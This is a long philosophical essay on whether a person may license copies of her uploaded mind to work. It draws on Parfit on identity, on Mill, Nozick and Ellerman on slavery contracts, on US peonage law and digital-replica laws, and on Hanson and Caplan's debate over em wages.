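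*Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (Nekhaev 2023) rejects Walker's view of persons as abstract entities and turns to agency law, in which one person can be responsible for what another did. The paper is about guilt, but perhaps Ruth could likewise have signed as the copies' agent. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), promoters bought wine on behalf of a hotel company they hadn't yet formed. They later formed the company and its customers drank the wine, but it collapsed without paying. The court made the promoters pay, because nobody can be the agent of a principal who doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, Ruth would owe the refund to the company she signed with, and the copies would owe nothing. American courts often let a new company adopt such a contract once it exists. A copy could do that too, but then its own agreement on Monday would bind it, and it would have to be free to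 refuse.

That may let the copy off too easily. Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that we can be complicit in past acts, or liable for them, even if we aren't the same agent as the person who did them. He models this on how one person can share responsibility for another's acts. We often hold people liable when they keep the proceeds of someone else's deal. So if Ruth had put the fee in an account for the copy, and the copy had spent it, the company could fairly ask for it back even if the copy were a different person from Ruth. But the copies get no money under this licence.

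### If identity matters less than continuity

Parfit's best-known argument starts with three identical brothers. Two have suffered irreversible brain damage, and a surgeon transplants one half of the third brother's brain into each of them. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, since they are two people and he was one, and there's no reason to pick one over the other, so strictly he is neither. Yet this is nothing like dying, because nearly everything he could want from survival is still there. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. Connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links.

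Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, applies this to promises. If a man is only weakly connected to the younger self who made a promise, it becomes more plausible that the promise no longer binds him. Parfit says his view of identity supports this claim but does not entail it. He was writing about people who change with age, but his argument extends easily to copies. On Monday morning the copy is as closely connected to the Ruth who signed as the biological Ruth is, so if the promise binds her, it binds the copy just as firmly.

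This gives the company a better argument than strict identity did, but the argument weakens as the copy lives through more subjective time. If the copy runs fast enough to live through a month in a day, a one-year licence would last about thirty years for it. Beck (1989) notes in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit thought connectedness falls considerably over twenty years, and that Parfit himself could remember very little from twenty years back. The copy would live through twenty years in about eight calendar months, so on Parfit's view it would by then be considerably less connected to the original who consented.

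The company could avoid this by resetting the copy every evening. Each morning the copy would again be closely connected to Friday's Ruth, and the promise would bind it as strongly as it did at first. But an employer shouldn't be able to keep a worker under an obligation forever by erasing the experience that would have released her. This suggests that connectedness to the signer, though it may be necessary for a promise to carry over, isn't sufficient.

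Suppose Ruth anticipates a change of heart and writes into the contract, "If a copy asks to stop, ignore it. I'm the one who gave my word." Parfit describes a similar case. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and regard her husband as a later self who has no power to release her.

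Beck replies that Parfit overlooks half of what his idea implies. If the older man is different enough that he can't release the wife from her promise, then he is also different enough that the young man had no right to give away his inheritance. Parfit himself says it's plausible to think "I can only bind my present self". The reply is even stronger against Ruth's clause. If the copy is so distinct from Ruth that it can't cancel her instruction, then she had no right to promise its labour. If it's close enough to her for the promise to be its own, then it can change its mind just as she can. Either way, the company can't use the clause to overrule a copy that wants to stop.

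We sometimes rightly ignore what someone asks for now. Odysseus told his crew to leave him tied to the mast however much he begged, and a smoker may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. Parfit allows for these cases because temptation or addiction clouds the person's judgement. A copy could panic on waking in a machine, and it might be sensible to wait an hour before acting on what it says. But Odysseus was glad of the ropes once the ship had passed the Sirens. A copy that calmly repeats its objection for a week isn't in his position, and if the company is going to delete it in April, it may not exist long enough to become glad that it was overruled.

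So under all three accounts a copy may stop. They disagree mainly about whether the copy made a promise that stopping would break. Since the copies separate at branching, each can withdraw only for itself, and forty might carry on while the others quit. Ruth can withdraw permission to start more copies, but she can't resign for those already running. A copy must also be able to go on existing after it quits. If the company deletes every copy that quits, one that stays may be doing so because of the threat.

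### Ninety-nine copies and one fee

Would Ruth be wise to sign in the first place? Suppose that she licenses 99 copies, that the work is a burden of 10 to each of them, and that she keeps the whole fee of 500. The units don't matter as long as they're the same for the burden and the fee. If she expects to be the one who goes home, she gains 500. If she gives herself an equal chance of being any of her 100 successors, her expected result is

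0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 10 = 5 − 9.9 = −4.9

and she should refuse. The figure is the average over everyone who comes out of the deal, because the total is 500 − 990 = −490 and there are 100 of them to share it. It becomes positive only when the fee is above 990, which is enough to cover every copy's burden.

A small change in the chance she gives herself of being the original could change her decision. She breaks even if that chance is 10/510, or just under 2%. Under the equal-chance rule, it is 1%.

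The rule is disputed because it's unclear what the 1% measures. When Ruth buys a lottery ticket, there's a fact about the draw that she doesn't know. But before a scan, she can know everything that will happen: one woman will leave the building and 99 copies will start work. If no copy is Ruth, she will certainly be the one who leaves, and 500 is the right answer. If every copy is Ruth, she will be all hundred people rather than one of them at random, and −490 is a better measure of her prospects than −4.9. On Parfit's view, there is no further fact about which one she will be, so the question is how much she should care about each of them.

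Ruth could also divide the chances differently. The scan splits her into two, the woman and the file, and the company later starts 99 copies from the file. If she gives each side of that first split an even chance, she has a 50% chance of being the original and an expected gain of 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 10 = 245, which is a reason to sign. She has a reason to refuse if she instead gives the original and each copy an equal chance, and the facts about the scan don't determine which method is correct.

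The 1% makes more sense after the branching. If all hundred woke in identical rooms with their eyes shut, each could sensibly put her chance of being the woman with the money at one in a hundred. So one could defend the equal-chance rule as a test of fairness, in which Ruth signs only what she would accept in one of those rooms. That gives her a good moral reason to use the 1%, but it doesn't make the 1% a forecast.

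Adding the burdens together also assumes that 99 copies suffer 99 times as much as one. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running exactly the same life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once, or no more valuable, since only one life has been lived. If identical burdens counted once, the total for Ruth's licence would be 500 − 10 = 490. But Kent's question concerns isolated, deterministic runs in identical surroundings, whereas Ruth's copies have different clients and will have different thoughts within minutes. A laboratory might want identical runs, but an accountancy firm needs its copies to do different work.

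Suppose the fee rises to 2,000. The average becomes (2,000 − 990)/100 = 10.1, so Ruth could sign in good conscience under the equal-chance test. A copy still spends the spring doing tax returns for nothing. We could tell it that the gamble was a good one. If a hundred friends draw lots for a bad job and you lose, it's fair to tell you that because you could have won, but this copy couldn't have turned out to be the woman who went home.

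We let people accept a burden now for a benefit later because the same person gets the benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many people think it wrong to trade one person's loss for another's gain like this, because the two lead separate lives. After the branching, the money makes Ruth's summer more pleasant, but that summer isn't in the copy's future on any of the three accounts. Ruth can use an expected value to judge whether a deal is prudent, but the calculation doesn't compensate the copy or justify the deal to a copy that objects.

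The calculation looks worse if the scan kills her, as an early scan probably would, because no version of her then receives the fee, which goes to her heirs.

### "Without the licence you wouldn't exist"

If the argument from consent fails, the company can still argue that the copy has no grounds for complaint. The company started the copy only because it had a licence to use it, so without the licence the copy wouldn't have existed. If the copy's weeks of work are on the whole worth living, the licence hasn't made the copy worse off.

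Parfit named this the non-identity problem. David Velleman's essay *Persons in Prospect* illustrates it with people in the twenty-second century who are short of resources because we wasted them. If we had turned down our thermostats and showered less, different couples would have conceived at different times, and these people would never have been born, so they can't say that we should have saved the resources for them.

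The fallback conflicts with the argument from consent, so the company has to choose between them. If the copy is Ruth, it would have existed without the licence, because Ruth would have gone home on Friday and had an ordinary weekend. The fallback works only if the copy is somebody new, and in that case Ruth's signature wasn't the copy's. On Parfit's view the company might partly make both claims, but each would then be weaker.

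The comparison with never existing also fails to justify how the company treats the copy once it is running, though it may show that *starting* the copy did no harm. By Tuesday the copy exists, and the company could pay it, let it stop or let it go on running after April. Any of these would be better for that same copy. The company may reply that it wouldn't have started the copy without the right to delete it. But parents who truthfully say they would never have had a son if they hadn't needed help on the farm still aren't entitled to work him to exhaustion.

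Gregory Kavka's slave-child case (1982) concerns the decision to create someone. A slaveholder offers to pay a couple for a child. They hadn't intended to have children, but they want a yacht, so they agree. The child grows up a slave, with a life that is restricted but worth living, and wouldn't have existed without the deal. Nearly everyone thinks the couple did something wrong, although it's hard to point to anyone they made worse off. Ruth is uncomfortably like the couple, with the company as the buyer and the fee in place of the yacht.

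Kavka's solution extends Kant's rule against treating rational beings merely as means, so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. The rule still allows creating someone partly as a means. People have had children partly so that the children would look after them in old age, and most of these parents also loved their children. A company can start a copy for a job without using it merely as a means if it pays the copy and finds it somewhere to live afterwards. A company breaks Kavka's rule if it sets a copy's deletion date before starting it and tells its staff to ignore complaints.

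One weakness of the rule is that it depends so much on the creator's attitude. Somebody who starts a copy by accident and leaves it running in misery hasn't created it as a means to anything, but that copy would have at least as much to complain about as one created for someone's use.

Seana Shiffrin replies by considering what happens to the person created. She argues that pain and injury are harms even when they come with larger benefits, so harming someone doesn't always mean making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. We may harm a person who can't consent in order to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a wreck. It's different if the harm only brings extra benefits. In her example, a rich man drops gold ingots from a plane onto people he can't ask, and one breaks someone's arm. The injured man may end up glad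 of the gold, but he is still owed an apology and probably compensation.

A copy started for the tax season is more like the man under the plane, because before it started there was nobody in danger to rescue. Starting the scan of someone who has died might count as a rescue, if the upload would be that person. The usual objection to Shiffrin is that her argument also counts against having children, because every child will suffer some harm it didn't agree to. She accepts that having children is morally less innocent than we like to think. For copies, her argument leads more naturally to the conclusion that whoever starts one for profit owes it something for its burdens, even if it's happy to be alive, than to a ban.

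The rights-based reply is that a benefit doesn't cancel a violation. Suppose the police lock a woman up overnight without grounds, and her house burns down while she is in the cell. The arrest saved her life, but it still violated her rights. Likewise, if nobody may own a person, starting a copy in order to own it wrongs the copy, however pleasant its weeks are. People can waive some of their rights, and one can object that a copy that is glad to exist would surely waive this one. But being glad to exist isn't agreeing to have an owner, and if the copy is somebody new, Ruth can't waive the right for it.

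The rights-based reply seems the strongest of the three against ownership, because it doesn't depend on the company's motives or on a new theory of harm. It's less useful against a licence that pays the copy, lets it quit and lets it go on living afterwards. Under such a licence, Shiffrin's reply still gives the copy a claim to compensation, but the case for calling its creation wrong is fairly weak.

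### Copies made for an afternoon

Most licensed copies might last less than a tax season. Ruth could start a copy at one o'clock to check a set of accounts and delete it at five. Hanson suggests that short-lived copies may see their ending as a small loss of memory. Similarly, a patient given certain sedatives can talk to the doctor throughout a procedure and remember none of it the next day, and few of us would say that somebody had died.

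Psychologically, this is a good comparison. The patient wakes with her memories up to the injection but none of the conversation, and at five o'clock Ruth has her memories up to the scan but none of the copy's afternoon. In both cases four hours of thoughts are lost, while a lifetime of memories and plans continues. If Parfit is right about what matters, almost everything the copy loses survives in Ruth.

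But the patient's brain carries on, while the copy's computation stops. If no copy is Ruth, deletion kills a person who is four hours old and has an adult's understanding of what is happening. Deletion isn't harmless under branching identity either. Cerullo says that a biological original who survives uploading will still face death as before, because he and the upload have become different selves. The same must hold for a copy that is deleted while its original lives.

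The comparison with forgetting also gets weaker the longer a copy runs. Forgetting an afternoon is trivial, but forgetting ten years would be a catastrophe for most people, and at some point in between, the copy will have made friends and started projects that Ruth has never heard of. If the 99 copies in the earlier example each work for three months, deleting them ends nearly 25 years of experience in total, though each copy loses only three months. The comparison doesn't apply at all if the scan killed Ruth and the company deletes her last copy, because forgetting requires someone who survives the loss.

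Some copies won't feel the way Hanson suggests they may. An operator could select the calm ones, or edit the others until they were calm, which raises separate doubts about what their agreement is worth. But if a copy sees its ending as the loss of an afternoon, and says so at five o'clock when it could just as easily say no, it's hard to see whom the deletion wrongs.

Suppose instead that at ten to five the copy says it has changed its mind and wants to go on. It may remember agreeing at lunch to a four-hour life, but the reasons for letting a copy stop work apply more strongly to one that wants to stay alive. Instead of deleting the copy or running it for ever, the operator can pause it and store its state, keeping only what has changed since one o'clock to save space. Pausing is a poor substitute for going on living, but unlike deletion it can be reversed.

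## When does a copy licence become a slavery contract?

Suppose the company stops relying on Ruth's signature and asks the copy itself to consent. A copy of Ruth wakes, learns what it is, takes an hour to calm down and reads a new contract. The company will pay the copy to prepare tax returns for three months, and the copy will give up the right to stop early. The copy thinks this over and agrees. Nobody has edited or threatened it. In the third week it wants to leave, and the company goes to court.

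A court could order the copy to finish the season, order it to pay for the company's loss, or award the company nothing. An ordinary employer can get at most money, whereas a slavery contract entitles the employer to the work itself, even if the worker later objects.

### Mill on selling your freedom

Slavery contracts were awkward for John Stuart Mill because *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society should leave adults alone in what concerns only themselves. He answers in the last chapter that we respect a man's choice partly because it is evidence that he finds what he chose at least bearable. If he stays in a miserable job that he could quit, he probably has his reasons. Once he has sold himself he can't quit, so his staying is no longer evidence that he finds his situation bearable. We also respect his choice out of regard for his liberty, but by selling himself he gives up all later use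 of it. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

The best reply to Mill is that we already let people give up much of their freedom irrevocably. A soldier who enlists for four years can go to prison for leaving in the second. A mother might sell herself into slavery to pay for her child's operation, and that might be what she most wanted to use her freedom for. Mill partly allows for this, since he grants that we continually have to accept limits on our freedom to meet the necessities of life. His argument is therefore strongest against a contract that takes all of it.

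The length of a copy's contract matters less than the share of the copy's remaining life that it takes up. For a woman of 40 who might live another 45 years, three months is about half of one percent of the time she has left. But if the company is going to delete the copy when a three-month contract ends, those months are the copy's whole life, and signing is the last free thing it does. Mill's argument therefore applies to the copy's three-month contract about as well as to a human's contract for life.

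### Nozick's yes

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, and answers "I believe that it would". He hardly argues for this, but it fits his general view that people have something like an owner's rights over themselves, including the right to sell. Lorenzo (2010) rejects this conclusion in the blog post *What is wrong with voluntary slavery*, but explains why it is hard to avoid. If slavery was wrong only because it was involuntary, banning the voluntary kind just restricts people's liberty to make contracts.

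A copy might have good reasons to bind itself. Suppose it asks the company to prepay a hundred years of storage, so that it has somewhere to go afterwards. The company won't pay that much for a copy that can leave at any time. If the copy's promise to stay isn't legally enforceable, the copy loses a deal that it wanted and understood.

Some libertarians reject Nozick's answer without giving up his respect for property. Kinsella (2026), in *Richman on Inalienable Rights*, holds that contracts only transfer title to resources and don't create binding obligations. He is writing about whether a constitution can bind citizens, but the same idea applies to jobs. The copy can agree to hand back money if it leaves, and the company can sue for that money, but the company never acquires title to the work. Most of the deal could still go ahead, because the company could pay for eight years of storage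 after each week of work, or about a hundred years over the season, without binding either party to continue.

Nozick's defenders could answer that an upload is itself a resource, since its whole state is a file that people can transfer on a disk. Someone who enslaves a human gets a body that the slave still has to move, whereas the buyer of an upload gets the file that produces its decisions.

### Ellerman on what nobody can hand over

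David Ellerman points out in *Inalienable Rights* (2010) that the ablest defenders of slavery justified it by the slaves' consent, open or implied, rather than by force. Roman law could treat a free man over 20 as a slave if he had let someone sell him so that he could share the price. In the late 1850s, Texas and Louisiana passed laws that let free Black people choose a master. The threat of expulsion made such choices less than free. Arkansas, for example, ordered its free Black residents to leave by the start of 1860 or be enslaved. A copy that must choose between service and deletion is in much the same position, though economic pressure can make people accept bad terms even without such an order.

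Ellerman's own objection would apply even to a perfectly free choice. Someone who rents a shovel from you decides how to use it and is responsible for the hole. You can't rent out your own actions in this way. Ellerman argues that you can at most obey, and the authorities then "count" your obedience as if you had handed yourself over, though you still make decisions and are responsible for them. The contract gives you the legal role of a thing while you remain a person, so nobody can really fulfil it, and Ellerman concludes that it is invalid. In his 2018 notes on the idea's history, he insists that responsibility *can't* be transferred, which is a stronger claim than that it shouldn't be.

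Ellerman's (2024) favourite example is the hired criminal, whom the courts convict along with the man who paid him. Likewise, if a company tells a copy to hide a client's income, the copy knows what it is doing, and no licence can make the crime solely the company's fault. Ellerman also uses coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife's legal personality merged into her husband's. Democratic countries abolished it even though wives had agreed to it when they married.

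The problem is that the argument also seems to invalidate ordinary employment contracts, and Ellerman accepts this. *Translatio versus Concessio* applies it to the employment contract, which he calls self-rental. In a passage Lorenzo quotes, Ellerman says that neither the length of the contract nor the pay affects whether a person's action can be transferred, so the contract of a well-paid plumber's assistant would be as void as a slave's.

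Most people will take this as a sign that the argument has missed what is special about slavery. An assistant keeps her agency and promises to use it in certain ways, and she can keep that promise. But somebody could also promise a lifetime of obedience and keep that promise, so courts need some other reason not to enforce it.

Uploads also test Ellerman's claim that a person can't transfer responsibility for her actions, because an operator could edit a copy until it did whatever he wanted. If he edits it only a little, it still makes its own decisions, and Ellerman is right that it remains responsible. If he edits it so heavily that the decisions are really his, responsibility moves to him, but he has turned the copy into a tool and the person who signed is no longer there to do the work.

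Ellerman's argument still supports the narrower claim that a copy must be able to refuse instructions, because it remains answerable for what it does under them. Mill's argument is better for showing that the copy must also be able to leave, because it doesn't imply that jobs people can quit are wrong. Nozick is right that a copy may want to commit itself, but it can do that by putting money at stake. So a court should treat the copy's agreement as it would a human employee's, and award the company damages at most.

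### Damages, debt and prison

Johanna Wagner, a soprano, agreed in November 1851 to sing at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London for three months from the following April, and nowhere else during that time. A rival theatre then offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor forbade her to sing for the rival, but said he could not make her sing for Lumley. A star could afford to wait out such an order, but a copy that needs wages to pay for its computer might have to go back to the employer it had left. Ordering it not to work elsewhere could therefore come close to forced labour.

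In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment (1865) bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. The Peonage Act of 1867 also bans holding people to labour to pay off a debt, and it expressly covers voluntary service. The Supreme Court distinguished peonage from ordinary work in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905). Someone may agree to work off a debt, but must be free to stop at any time, with no consequence worse than a suit for damages.

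Alabama tried to get round this. In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month and took $15 in advance. He left after little more than a month. Under Alabama law, a worker who left without repaying an advance was presumed to have meant to defraud his employer from the start, and a rule of evidence stopped Bailey from testifying about what he had intended. The court fined him $30 and costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he couldn't pay.

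The Supreme Court struck down the presumption in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Justice Hughes wrote that states could easily defeat the Thirteenth Amendment if they could force people to work by calling it the enforcement of a contract with an advance. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that breaking a labour contract was wrong and that adding a fine to the damages only strengthened the motive to do right. His point would be fair if Bailey could easily pay the fine, but a man without money had to work it off as a convict, so he could leave safely only if he could repay the advance.

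A copy licence could use the same trick. One clause might let the copy resign whenever it likes, while another requires a copy that resigns to immediately repay the cost of its scan and hardware or shut down. The copy would be formally free to leave, as Bailey was.

The Thirteenth Amendment might not protect an upload. It bans slavery and involuntary servitude without saying who is protected, but in 2012 a federal judge in San Diego dismissed a suit on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas because he read the Amendment as protecting only persons. A copy that can argue its own case would have a much stronger claim than an orca, but a court would still have to decide that it was a person.

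### From indenture to uploads

Courts used to force people to complete labour contracts. Many English people who went to America in the seventeenth century paid for the voyage with an indenture, typically of four to seven years. The master could sell the remaining years to someone else. If a servant ran away, a court would send him back with extra time to serve, which in Maryland was ten days for every day he had missed. But the servant was still a legal person who could complain to a court, and at the end of his term he left with "freedom dues", which might include clothes, corn or tools.

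The Indiana Supreme Court decided differently in the case of Mary Clark (1821), a Black woman who had bound herself to Johnston for 20 years as a housemaid. Johnston argued that she had signed freely. The court held that her request to leave showed her service was now involuntary, and it set her free. Mill made a similar point about evidence nearly four decades later in *On Liberty*. The same reasoning applies to the copy that asks to leave in its third week. Its request is better evidence of whether it is serving willingly than what it signed in its first week.

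Clark could at least reach a court. An upload is in a weaker position than an indentured servant, who could escape his master by running into the woods. Anywhere an upload could go belongs to the company, and the operator supplies everything it sees and hears. The operator could show it a false date, or a forged letter from a judge rejecting its complaint. If it resigns anyway, the operator can reset it to the previous evening, and it won't remember having resigned.

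The length of a contract is hard to define when the company controls how fast an upload runs. At thirty times human speed, an upload would serve a seven-year indenture in 85 calendar days. If it sued and the court took six months to hear the case, it would experience a 15-year wait. Slowing an upload down can be just as bad. If a copy must experience 30 days of notice before it can leave, the company can keep it from ever leaving by pausing it on the second day.

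A master who killed his servant lost the rest of the servant's labour and might have to answer for the death. If the operator deletes a troublesome copy and restarts it from last week's backup, he loses only a week of work and leaves no body as evidence. Because deletion does him so little harm, his threat to delete a copy is easier to believe.

### What actors sign

Actors already negotiate contracts for digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a person's face or voice. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, many feared that studios would reproduce them without extra pay or approval (Music Times, *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands*, 2026). The contract their union, SAG-AFTRA, won that year is the nearest thing we have to a working copy licence. A studio that makes a replica with an actor's cooperation must get her consent to a reasonably specific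 description of the use and pay her for the days she would have had to work in person. To use the replica in another film, it must get separate consent and bargain over the pay. Her consent continues after her death unless she limited it.

The union's 2025 video-game agreement also lets performers suspend consent during a strike, so that a company can't use their replicas to generate new material. This term comes closest to letting a replica stop work, though the human decides.

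California's AB 2602, in force since 2025, applies similar principles to contracts outside Hollywood. It covers clauses that let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. The law cancels such a clause only if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating those rights nor a union agreement covering them. A vague clause can therefore survive if a lawyer negotiated it, and a person with no lawyer is protected only if the clause is vague. The law sets no minimum pay.

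The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against unauthorised replicas. Its sponsors introduced the latest version in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. It still has to pass the full Senate and the House. The right would belong to everyone, famous or not. Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* notes that people could license it but couldn't assign it while they were alive. That rule would suit uploads well if the copy held the right, because the copy could then agree to work for a company without selling itself.

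Denmark's bill, L 49, relies more on consent that people can take back. The culture minister introduced it on 8 October 2026, and the government wants it in force in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*. It was in committee after its first reading when the Bosnian broadcaster RTV Slon reported on it. Under the ministry's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and whoever publishes the imitation has to prove that it was given. People can withdraw consent at any time for future publication. But if the consent was part of a contract, withdrawing it doesn't end the contract, and ordinary contract law governs what follows. The copy should be able to stop on roughly the same terms, though it may owe the company something for stopping. Cyprus adopted a similar law in March 2026,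 which requires express consent, according to Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *Can Someone Digitally Copy Your Face And Voice?* (2026).

Read literally, almost none of these provisions would cover the copies of Ruth. The American laws cover a person's voice and visual likeness, and a copy that types tax returns uses neither. The Danish bill covers only imitations made available to the public. The NO FAKES Act also defines a replica partly by the real person not having performed, so the company could argue that every copy is Ruth and that she therefore did perform.

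More importantly, the laws and agreements protect only the person imitated. This makes sense for a replica, which is assumed to have no interests. A studio can run an actor's replica all night, make it repeat a death scene 500 times and delete it when the film is finished. Nobody needs to ask how fast it runs, whom it can talk to or whether it minds. If we applied the pay formula unchanged to uploaded minds, the company would pay a sensible amount for every day that 99 copies worked, but all the money would go to Ruth and none to the copies.

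### A sample licence

A better licence would have two agreements. In the first, Ruth lets the company start copies from her scan, and she can withdraw that permission for copies it hasn't started yet. In the second, each copy makes its own terms with the company. Before signing, the copy gets a week to decide, as measured by its own experience, along with an independent adviser and a guarantee that it can refuse and go on existing. The second agreement might look like this.

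| Clause | What the company and the copy agree |
|---|---|
| Task | The copy prepares personal tax returns for clients of the Leeds office. Other work needs a new agreement. |
| Number of copies | The company may start ten copies from the scan. Each signs for itself, and the company may not duplicate a running copy. |
| Subjective duration | The job lasts at most 90 days as the copy experiences them, with at most eight hours of work in each. |
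| Speed | The copy runs at between one and four times human speed, can check an outside clock, and can ask for normal speed to deal with people outside. |
| Editing | The company makes no change to the copy's mind, resets included, unless the copy agrees to that particular change. |
| Sublicensing | The company may not lend, sell or move the copy to another firm or computer without its agreement. |
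| Pay | The copy earns a human accountant's hourly rate for its subjective hours, in an account it controls. The company pays its running costs. |
| Outside contact | The copy has a private line to its adviser, to an inspector and to anyone else willing to talk to it. |
| Refusal | The copy may refuse an instruction or resign at once. The company may claim proven losses of up to a week's pay. |
| End | The copy may move to another host, pause or choose deletion. If it doesn't choose, the company pauses it and keeps its state, using money set aside before it started. |

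A company could accept these terms. At £25 an hour, each copy would earn £18,000 for its 720 hours. At four times human speed, the season's work would take about 23 calendar days, and the company would have ten accountants who knew the same clients and methods from the first day. Storing the paused copies afterwards should also be cheap, because they share most of their data with the original scan.

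Removing a clause from a copy licence can make the job worse, but the copy isn't owned as long as it can still leave. Without a clause defining the task, the copy has a vague job, as many people do. Without a limit on duration, the job has no end date. A copy that works for nothing may be a volunteer, and one that runs too fast has an exhausting or lonely job. These are all reasons to complain, sometimes very good ones.

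The sublicensing clause is a harder case because slaveholders also sold people. American sports teams often trade players to other cities without asking them, but the team doesn't own the player, because he can retire. Similarly, trading a copy without its consent would be an unpleasant term of employment if the copy could resign on arrival, and the sale of a person if it couldn't.

Removing the refusal clause turns the job into servitude most directly, because the company can then force the copy to work. Removing the clause on what happens at the end has nearly the same effect. If the host will delete a copy that resigns, the copy's choice is like the one Arkansas gave free Black residents in 1859, who had to leave the state or be enslaved. Without the editing clause, the company can let the copy resign, reset it to the morning before, and try a different approach to keep it working. The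 copy therefore needs all three clauses, since the company can use a gap in any one of them to get round the others.

The outside line helps show whether the company is keeping to the other clauses. Without a private way to reach anyone, a copy can't prove that the company is cheating, and a public inspector would have only the company's records to go on. A decent company might respect every other clause anyway, and the copy would then be free, though it could hardly be sure of that.

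The duplication rule in the clause on numbers needs the same care. Starting an eleventh copy from Ruth's scan breaks the agreement with her, but the new copy can still read its own contract and refuse. Duplicating a copy in its third week creates somebody who remembers signing and is already partway through the work. The company should stop and ask the new copy whether it wants the job, for the same reasons that applied to Ruth's signature.

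In some jobs, workers can't be free to leave at any moment. A copy of a surgeon operating through a robot shouldn't be able to resign mid-operation. A human surgeon also has a duty to stay until a colleague can take over. The licence can include that duty as long as the wait for a replacement is short and the company can't extend it, for instance by never finding one.

The limit on damages is the hardest figure to set. A week's pay, or £1,400 for seven eight-hour days, gives the company some compensation for the disruption and still lets the copy leave. If the licence set the limit at £1 million, the copy could never pay it, and if the company could then make it work off the debt, this would be peonage. There's no exact figure at which damages become too high, but a reasonable test is whether the copy could pay them from its earnings and still afford a computer to run on.

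## Would a market in copies lead to slavery?

The company in Leeds can pay each copy £25 an hour only as long as its clients will pay that much. Suppose a rival starts a thousand copies of another accountant, who is willing to work for less. The Leeds company will have to cut its prices, and may then be unable to afford the terms of its licence. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in detail where this sort of competition might lead. In 2016 he and Bryan Caplan, a friend and fellow economist at George Mason University, argued on their blogs about whether it would end in slavery.

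### How copying pushes wages down

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world has more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she will plausibly agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy has to start in debt for its computer.

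Suppose an uploaded lawyer costs £1 an hour to run and thinks life is worth living on £1.10, while lawyers currently earn £25. She has a reason to keep copying herself until the extra lawyers push the rate down to about £1.10. The outcome changes little if 99 out of 100 uploaded lawyers find this repugnant and refuse, because the one who agrees can supply the whole market. A large share of all lawyers would then be copies of that one lawyer, and many of the earlier lawyers would have lost their jobs, even though the total number had risen.

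Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this to most jobs, because an employer could train one upload and copy it a million times. In a passage that Caplan quotes on the economics site Econlib, Hanson expects wages to fall to near the full cost of the hardware that runs the workers. He calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Talented workers would lose most of their wage premium, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

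The forecast assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't agreed not to compete with one another. If one lawyer's copies did all the legal work, they could agree to stop copying and demand higher pay. Hanson suggested in a 1994 article that some copy families would centralise such decisions. But the agreement would hold only until another lawyer began making copies of herself who worked for less.

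Subsistence for an upload means a computer, energy and cooling, so it needn't involve hunger or dirt. Hanson thinks that poor uploads would spend most of their time working but could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. The £1.10 in the example is based on a guess that typical pay would be about 10% above subsistence, made in a comment, apparently by Hanson, under Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016). Biological humans could do very well, because they would own much of the capital. Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought that growing populations make people richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out that the slogan means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Marx predicted.

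Low pay isn't slavery, and most people in history were poor without anyone owning them. But quitting a job takes savings. A copy that earns 10% more than its running costs has to work for ten months to afford one month without a job. Unlike a poor human, it can run more slowly. If costs fall in proportion to speed, savings that cover one month at full speed will last ten months at a tenth of the speed, though the copy would have to speed up again for interviews. Hanson relies on this option when he argues that uploads could become poorer and remain free.

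### Caplan's forecast

Caplan doesn't dispute that copying would be cheap, but he objected on Econlib in June 2016 that employers would copy different people from the ones Hanson has in mind. He suggested they would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. In another Econlib post that year, he said that if firms copied such people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

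In July, Caplan explained more fully why he expects a large majority of uploads to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argues that most humans wouldn't see uploads as human, so uploads wouldn't count as human under the law either. On Econlib he added that people would probably treat uploads worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people stop caring about someone once they learn that he is a machine. A reader replied that uploads could beg for their lives and write to their representatives, and recalled a story about a man wracked with guilt for hurting a robot. These fictional examples aren't good evidence of how people would vote.

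If the law offers no protection, the humans who start the first copies can choose whom to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Caplan expects them to act in their own interest. A docile slave is more profitable than a rebellious one because the owner spends nothing on frightening him. Slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, and choosing the right brain to copy would be quicker.

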